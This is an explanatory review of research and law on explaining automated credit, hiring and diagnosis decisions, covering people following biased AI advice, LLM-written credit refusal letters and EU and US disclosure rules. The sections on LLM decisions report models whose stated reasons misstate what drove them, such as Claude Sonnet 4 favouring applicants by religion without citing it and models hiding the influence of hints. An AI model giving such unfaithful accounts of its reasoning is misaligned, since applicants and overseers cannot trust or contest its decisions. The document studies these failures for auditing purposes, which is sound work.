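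Goyal and colleagues provide the best experimental support for better formats. After the first ten loan applicants, they told participants that the model accepted women at less than 80% of the rate for men. They also showed some participants which colleges had mostly women students. Participants then judged ten more applicants.

For the model that used colleges, the disclosures and explanations together made people more aware of the unfairness and led them to accept more women. Without explanations, people who learned about both the bias and the colleges still recognized the unfairness more often, but parity did not change significantly. They may have known that the model was biased without knowing which predictions the bias had affected. The explanations could help by showing how much the college had counted for each applicant.

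This result suggests that explanations can help, but only after someone has measured the bias. A lender that knows its model accepts too few women could correct or replace the model instead of asking loan officers to compensate for it case by case. The experiment also compared earlier and later decisions by the same people, who had just received a lesson on discrimination. That lesson could account for some of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last. Participants may also have accepted more women without identifying the ones the model had misjudged.

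Evidence is mixed on whether professional training protects people from an AI's errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gave experienced X-ray readers both a heat map and the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so experience seems to offer some protection.

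*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger losses. The experiment gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. On those, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. These studies concern wrong advice in general, so they can't show whether a course on reading explanations would help people detect bias. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly assigns the training.

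### Résumé screening with biased AI

Recent hiring experiments show how strongly a biased tool can influence people. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, and had usable data from 528 of them. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White, two were from one other racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. Because people had to choose three, they nearly always favored one of the two groups. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and varied their bias. These are the results for high-status jobs:

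| AI recommendations | Share favoring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Participants with hiring experience did not resist the bias significantly better than others. Even people who called the recommendations poor often followed them. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* therefore argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve the problem.

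Wilson and colleagues also tried a simple form of bias training, in which some participants first took an implicit association test that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The test appeared to shift choices by about 13% toward candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the test helps.

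The experiment included no explanations, so it didn't test whether they would have reduced the effect. Its results probably also overstate how closely recruiters would follow a biased tool. The researchers matched the four qualified candidates for quality, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's suggestion and could use it as a tiebreaker. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them neutral. Two White candidates on one shortlist could be the best two, and a list of reasons for choosing them might look proper. An employer could find this kind of bias more reliably by counting whom the tool recommends across hundreds of jobs.

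AI can still help recruiters when it gives them new information about candidates. *Better Together* (2025) found in experiments that finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. A higher pass rate benefits the employer, but it doesn't show whether the process unfairly excluded anyone.

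*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a working recruitment platform's database themselves with automatic matching and with a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. Wilson and colleagues' participants had less than a minute per résumé, so giving recruiters more time may be a better safeguard than adding an explanation for them to read in the same amount of time.

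## Reasons written by language models for credit decisions

Applicants who are refused credit normally get a letter rather than a table of SHAP values, and developers now use language models to write these letters. A language model can put another model's attributions into words, so that someone can check the text against the figures. Alternatively, it can decide on the application and generate reasons for its decision, but then there are no figures to check the reasons against.

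### The 2026 audit of a credit explanation

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a system of the first kind with public data on 32,581 consumer loans, 21.8% of which ended in default. Four tree ensembles and a neural network each estimated the risk of default, and a small second network combined their estimates. This stacked model reached an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.940 for a random forest and 0.866 for logistic regression. At the thresholds they used, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than the random forest did.

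To explain a prediction, they ran SHAP and LIME on the whole stacked model, rescaled the results and averaged them. They gave the four features with the largest effects, including the direction of each, to phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, and asked for two or three sentences. They then checked the text in three ways:

- Every feature it names must be among the four supplied.
- Each feature must have the same direction of effect as in the attributions.
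- The feature with the largest effect must appear.

The published result is for one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model estimated the risk of default at 94%.

| Feature | Effect in the attributions | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised the risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
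| Venture loan | Lowered the risk (−0.072) | Raised the risk |
| Income | Lowered the risk (−0.057) | Raised the risk |
| Age | Lowered the risk (−0.009) | Raised the risk |

The text failed all three checks. It reversed the direction of three of the four features it named, left out the loan amount, and added age, which was not on the list. Pratama and Tseng write that the prompt contained the directions that the language model got wrong, but this can't be true of age if the list omitted it.

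They plausibly suggest that phi-2's general associations about lending, such as venture loans being risky, overrode the figures. They also blame unstable attributions, because income raised the risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This argument is weaker, because SHAP measures from a baseline. Income would count against low earners and in favor of high earners even if a higher income always reduced the risk, so an even split doesn't make the direction unreliable for any one applicant.

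A single case shows that such errors happen, but Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that it can't show how often.

### Error rates by type

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, provide the missing rates. They took 100 people with unfavorable predictions from each of four datasets, including German Credit, and used TreeSHAP to explain the random forests behind the predictions. Five language models then wrote explanations based on the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth, from a different company, extracted the claims so that the researchers could compare them with the original figures. These are the error rates on German Credit:

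| Language model | Wrong value | Wrong direction | Wrong rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Large | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 8.3% | 32.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 39.5% | 26.0% |

The rates are per feature, and each letter explains three features. Between 2% and 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters therefore gave the wrong direction for at least one feature, as did between 7% and 22% of GPT-4.1's. The low end of each range applies if the errors were concentrated in the same letters, and the high end if each was in a different letter. The two most expensive models were the most faithful, so the stronger models now available may be more faithful.

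Across all four datasets, 86% of the statements that got the direction of a factor's effect wrong presented something in the person's favor as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In German Credit, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but it sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini always described it as one.

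A language model can reverse a feature's effect in a way that is hard to spot, as this invented example shows. A bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The average risk is 20%, and the applicant's is 38%. The size of the loan added 14 points, her existing debts added 7, and her three years in the same job subtracted 3. The language model writes, "You asked for a large loan, you already have other debts, and three years with your employer is too short to show a stable income." This explanation lists the right features in the right order, with the right number of years, but it treats her time in the job as raising her risk when it lowered it. She might wait two more years before applying again. If the bank's model adds up these figures, her risk with a loan of average size would have been 24%, low enough for her to borrow immediately.

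Some of these errors start before the language model writes anything, because the features it receives are ranked by absolute SHAP value, as in some of the commercial credit tools. In a third of the cases from a dataset on school students, all three supplied features had counted in the student's favor, so none was a true reason for the prediction of failure. Both Mistral models then presented strengths as weaknesses, and explanations for students who had never failed a class mentioned "challenges in the past".

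The errors can also affect some groups more than others. On German Credit, GPT-4o mini ranked the checking account first regardless of its SHAP rank, so it identified the most important feature correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. Hiding the applicant's sex from the language model doesn't reliably fix such gaps, because they come from other features. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant gaps in faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

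### A true reason can still be bad advice

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family refused public housing for having too many assets. The explanation, written by the language model Gemma 4 12B, is true, but the family also owns a suitable home, which bars them under a separate rule. If they reduce their assets and reapply, they will be refused again.

Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on rules for public benefits and computer access, where software can work out every reason for a refusal exactly. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, explanations from the five strongest commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, while those from open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more separate reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

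This measure is lenient because it doesn't require the explanation to state the right change. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, following their advice exactly would have worked in 8% to 56% of cases. Credit scores are less clear-cut than these rules, but a lender that also has several fixed grounds for refusal would face the same problem.

### When the language model makes the decision

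If a language model approves or refuses loans itself, researchers can change one input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that input. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this test and ran it on seven models from 2025, using lending, hiring and university admissions tasks.

Two loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. The model cited the applicant's debt relative to income as the reason for the rejection, but in the approval it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

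A language model can give different answers to the same application, so one such pair proves little. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often. Across 2,500 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved about 92 more applicants from minority religions, a difference of 3.7 percentage points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

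Each of the seven models had at least one influence on its loan decisions that it rarely mentioned. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, favored applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points. The effects are small, and the loan applications were synthetic. The method can also miss hidden influences. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the method found the bias in 85% of cases. It can only test influences proposed by a person or another language model.

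A model can also name a factor that made no difference. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tests for this. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the decision, and sufficient if the decision stays the same when the factor remains and other changeable information is removed. A lender needs both tests because the first, like ablation, misses true reasons when an applicant has two problems and either alone is enough for a refusal.

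Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products and name the attribute that mattered most. They also fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices. The regression predicted 80% of new choices correctly, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the regression, since it mispredicted a fifth of the choices.

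*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added misleading hints to medical questions for three commercial models. Accuracy fell substantially, and two of the models almost never acknowledged that a hint had influenced them. Physicians saw differences in quality between the models' explanations, while lay readers rated them all about equally good. Loan applicants probably can't be relied on either to notice when a letter misstates the reasons for a credit decision.

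### Attribution methods on language models

A lender could run an attribution method on a language model instead of asking it for its reasons. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used SHAP on four small models that predicted loan repayment, which took about 440 model runs per application. The models' answers about the direction of each feature's effect matched SHAP for 25% to 67% of the 12 numerical features, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. However, the researchers asked about each feature by name without showing an application, so the answers may reflect what the models learned about lending in general rather than how they made these predictions.

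Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared six methods on models that classify film reviews and tweets by sentiment. They used four measures:

- Agreement with human reasoning compares a method's ranking of the important words with rankings by three machine learning experts.
- Robustness is the change in the explanation when the text changes slightly, so a low score is good.
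- Consistency tests whether two versions of a model that have similar attention weights also get similar explanations.
- Contrastivity is the difference between the explanations for opposite classes, such as positive and negative.

These are the scores for the largest model on film reviews. The last column is the average of the four measures, with robustness subtracted from 1.

| Method | Human agreement | Robustness | Consistency | Contrastivity | Average |
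|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.577 | 0.881 |
| SHAP | 0.663 | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.545 | 0.743 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.301 | 0.980 | 0.394 | 0.597 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.198 | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.937 | 0.553 |
| Attention weights | 0.065 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.524 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.650 | 0.037 | −0.975 | 0.364 | 0.251 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs. The published averages differ from those given by the formula for every method except SHAP. LIME ranks first in both, but Grad-CAM ranks fourth in the published averages and last by the formula.

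LIME's lead doesn't make it the most faithful method, because none of the four measures tests whether the highlighted words drove the prediction. Much of that lead comes from agreement with human reasoning, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Without that measure, the gap between LIME and SHAP shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08. Attention weights get a nearly perfect consistency score because that measure compares explanations with the attention weights themselves. These models only classify texts, so the ranking may not hold for a model that writes letters.

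### What to check before sending a letter

In the United States, the reasons in a refusal notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the official guidance that Shanklin and colleagues quote. A lender that uses a language model only to write these reasons should therefore give it the credit model's feature attributions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when language models ranked a credit model's features without attributions, their rankings agreed only partly with SHAP and the model's coefficients.

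The lender then has to compare every value, direction and ranking in the finished letter with those figures. Pratama and Tseng argue that this needs no further model, but software first has to extract the claims from the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model for the extraction and a simple rule for the comparison, then sends any errors back for correction. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 texts by hand and found extraction errors in six. If a letter fails the check, Pratama and Tseng recommend sending a fixed template instead, which may be all a lender needs for three or four standard reasons.

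The lender should also rerun its credit model with the changes that the letter suggests. Asking another language model whether the reasons are correct is a poor substitute. In Arunkumar V's tests, three language models used as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, but these ratings were of little use for telling useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge could almost always tell them apart.

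If the language model also makes the decision, checking individual letters isn't enough. The religion effect in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions became clear only over thousands of paired applications, so a lender would have to run a similar test before using the model, and again whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

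## A refused phone contract and the legal duty to explain

The leading European judgment on what a company must tell people it refuses came from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a phone contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit ratings. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to this information. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

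Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But according to that information her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had broken the law. Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court. In 2022 that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what such a company has to provide. The CJEU answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

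### What the Vienna court's expert wanted to see

The Vienna court had first appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For a simple model, this information would fit in a small table. In this invented example, a phone company accepts customers with 500 points or more.

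| Factor | Her data | Her points | Points for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 500 | 500 |
| Age | 24 | −20 | +20 from age 25 |
| Area of residence | C | −20 | 0 in area B, +20 in area A |
| Past phone bills | All paid | +20 | 0 with no history, −20 with unpaid bills |
| Total | | 480 | |

The company could truthfully tell this customer that it weighted the three factors equally, since each can change the score by up to 40 points. She still wouldn't know why she was 20 points short. With the table, she would notice that the company has her old address in area C. She now lives in area B, and with the correct address she would have scored 500 and received the contract.

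The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her. If the list showed other customers in area C losing no points, the table would be wrong.

### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of such a decision. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest certain automated decisions. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons.

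Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose the phone company had used a model with 500 decision trees that each apply six tests to a customer's data. A full log of one decision would contain 3,000 test results. The log would be faithful, but the customer still wouldn't know that she was refused because of her address. The company can't use this complexity as an excuse for explaining less. A five-row table of points would probably qualify, since the CJEU objected to formulas that people can't follow, not to all formulas.

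The words "actually applied" also rule out explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In CK's case, the CJEU held that if the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let a person check that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU treated this as a question about whether the person's data are correct, and pointed to another part of Article 15, which gives access to those data. CK can demand a faithful explanation, but the CJEU didn't say how she could check whether she has received one.

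The CJEU also did not decide what CK should get. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU only interprets EU law, and the national court has to apply the answer. It did suggest that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation.

### Trade secrets

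A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that countries can't fix the outcome in advance, because the law requires the authority or court to weigh each case.

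In the invented example, the phone company might object that competitors could copy its list of areas. A court could let it keep the full list secret but require it to tell the customer that area C had lowered her score by 20 points and that area B would have been enough. The CJEU didn't say how much weight secrecy should get, but it repeated that secrecy should not justify withholding all information. This procedure also partly addresses the question about accuracy, since the authority or court can compare the explanation with material that the applicant never sees.

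### Which decisions the European rules cover

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might argue that a human made the final decision. A related problem in CK's case was that Dun & Bradstreet produced the rating but the mobile operator refused her. The CJEU had considered credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the European rules, the court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

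Two newer laws also cover decisions in which people take part:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Mainly those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision |
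| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit and recruitment | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The credit directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They are the most useful of the three for many loan applicants, because a bank can't avoid them by having an employee approve the model's recommendation.

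Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is separate from those requirements but covers only high-risk systems, so a postponement could affect it in practice. For now, a refused borrower has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR or the credit directive. Article 86 also wouldn't help a shopper whose payment was blocked by a fraud model, because the Act's list of high-risk credit systems excludes fraud detection.

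### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have to explain refusals even if the applicant doesn't ask. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to send adverse action notices that specifically and accurately state the principal reasons for a refusal or a higher interest rate. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

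It also requires less. A notice lists reasons, usually no more than four, and doesn't have to describe how the lender combined them or what would have led to approval. The list can alert an applicant to an error in her credit file. But if the entries are correct and she objects to how the lender used them, the notice gives her little information to support her objection.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. The circulars only interpret the law, so lenders would still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars, although there would be less official guidance on what counts as specific.

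In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk with two other agencies. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies considered too novel and fast-changing. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, objected that this left bankers to sort out the risks themselves. A bank that lets a language model decide on loans would have to do so.

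In November the OCC followed with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the current American administration's term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework covers credit decisions and lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain and that banks' legal obligations stay the same. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't even expected to use it to assess themselves.

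Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also objects, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary gives the last objection some support. According to the summary, examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category or require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but a bank's board may establish one.

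Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models. The law already requires the explanation in most respects. The audits would add more, because an applicant who receives four reasons can't tell whether the model used them.

### The Italian loan decisions

People can ask for an explanation only if they know whom to ask. On 7 October 2026, the Italian data protection authority adopted two decisions that concern this earlier step. The European Data Protection Board published a summary in November. Kerry Thornhill, who read the decisions in Italian, describes them in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026).

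An employee of the Italian postal company Poste Italiane applied for a loan through its portal, and the lender, Deutsche Bank, refused her. She complained that the bank had entered her existing debts and net income on a platform the two companies shared, where colleagues who handled loan files could read them. The authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000. The companies had described themselves as processing data for each other, but the authority found that each was separately responsible for the data. Their privacy notices should therefore have named both as recipients.

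The decisions don't establish a right to better reasons, since the authority made no finding that the refusal was automated and didn't assess whether the explanation she received was adequate. According to the bank, applicants learn only the outcome, through Poste, and never see the credit analysis. An applicant could send a request to Poste and learn nothing, because Poste didn't make the decision. CK's case was similar in that a phone company refused her but a rating company had the reasons.

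### What each method gives someone who wants to object

The customer with the wrong address is a useful test case for the methods. Suppose the average customer has 515 points, of which 10 come from age, none from the area and 5 from past bills. Measured from that average, her SHAP values are −30 for age, −20 for the area and +15 for past bills. They add up to −35, the difference between her score of 480 and the average. The nearest counterfactual is that she would have been accepted at age 25.

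| What she wants to argue | SHAP values | Nearest counterfactual | Full table of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has the wrong address | Shows that the area counted against her | Gives no hint | Shows that the area counted against her |
| The right address would have been enough | Doesn't show this | Doesn't show this | Shows this: 480 becomes 500 |
| The company shouldn't judge people by area | Shows that it did | Gives no hint | Shows the rule, but not the reason for it |
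| The company used a different calculation | Can't show this | Can't show this | Can't show this |

SHAP values suit the American duty best, because they rank the factors that counted against an applicant. In FinRegLab's tests, the best tools used only the SHAP values that raised an applicant's risk. But SHAP values leave out the decision threshold, so an applicant can't use them to work out whether correcting a mistake would change the result. They also provide little information about the procedure, which the European standard requires companies to explain. A list of the top four factors could also omit data that the company used.

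A counterfactual matches the CJEU's suggestion most closely and is easy to understand, and someone can test it by running the model on the changed data. But the counterfactual about her age, though true, is useless to this customer because she can't change her age and it wouldn't lead her to check her address. The company could give a better explanation by listing every factor that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different, which here would include the area. The CJEU's wording, which concerns how far a variation in the data would have changed the result, allows this.

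The full table would help her most, but it is available only if the company uses a glass-box model. Even then, it shows the rule without justifying it. To argue that the company shouldn't deduct points for living in area C, she would need to know whether people there leave more bills unpaid and whether the rule mostly affects a legally protected group. No explanation of her own score includes this information. The limit is partly mathematical, since Günther and colleagues proved that an accurate explanation of one decision can leave people knowing nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

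SmarterArticles quotes a Polish legal scholar, Łukasz Górski, who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That seems too strong when a customer's address is wrong, since the customer could use either SHAP values or the table to find the mistake. It is closer to the truth when the data are correct but the customer thinks the rule is unfair.

### When the company prefers not to be challenged

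All of this assumes that the company tries to give the most useful explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers a company whose interests are opposed to the applicant's. The company wants an accurate model, and it wants explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest.

They argue that such a company has an easy task. A model represents the applicant's situation only coarsely and incompletely, which limits what any explanation can mention. Even within those limits, a decision has no single correct explanation. The company can therefore choose among several defensible ones, without falsifying anything or designing its model to fool a particular explanation method.

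The phone company could do this by choosing a reference customer. Shanklin and colleagues recommend comparing refused applicants with someone who was just accepted. Four kinds of customers would score exactly 500, including these two:

| Reference customer | Difference due to age | Difference due to area | Difference due to past bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, area C, no history | −40 | 0 | +20 |
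| Under 25, area B, all bills paid | 0 | −20 | 0 |

Both rows correctly account for the 20 missing points. With the first, the company would tell her she was refused because of her age, which she can hardly dispute. With the second, it would name her area, and she would find the mistake. An employee who prepares these explanations might choose the first without bad intent, because it leads to fewer complaints.

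One answer to Bordt and colleagues, in line with Shanklin and colleagues' approach, is that the law can limit this freedom. If explanations are meant to let people contest decisions, the company should report factors that could be wrong or unlawful before those that nobody can dispute. A regulator could also require each company to choose its method and reference customer in advance and use them for everyone. The company could then no longer choose the most convenient explanation in each case, but it could still pick a method that tends to produce convenient ones.

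Rudin would use a glass-box model and publish the calculation, so no one would have to select what to include in the explanation. This works well for three factors. If the model has 40, someone has to summarize it for the customer and still has to choose what to include, though the choice is smaller.

Having someone outside the company run the model is a more reliable check. An authority that has the model and the customer's correct address can run it once and see that she should have been accepted, whatever explanation the company gave her. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets could give authorities and courts what they need for this check, if they request enough material and have staff who can use it. But the procedure starts only after someone complains, and a customer who has been told that she is too young would probably not complain. It can also be slow. CK won her case in Austria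 in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.
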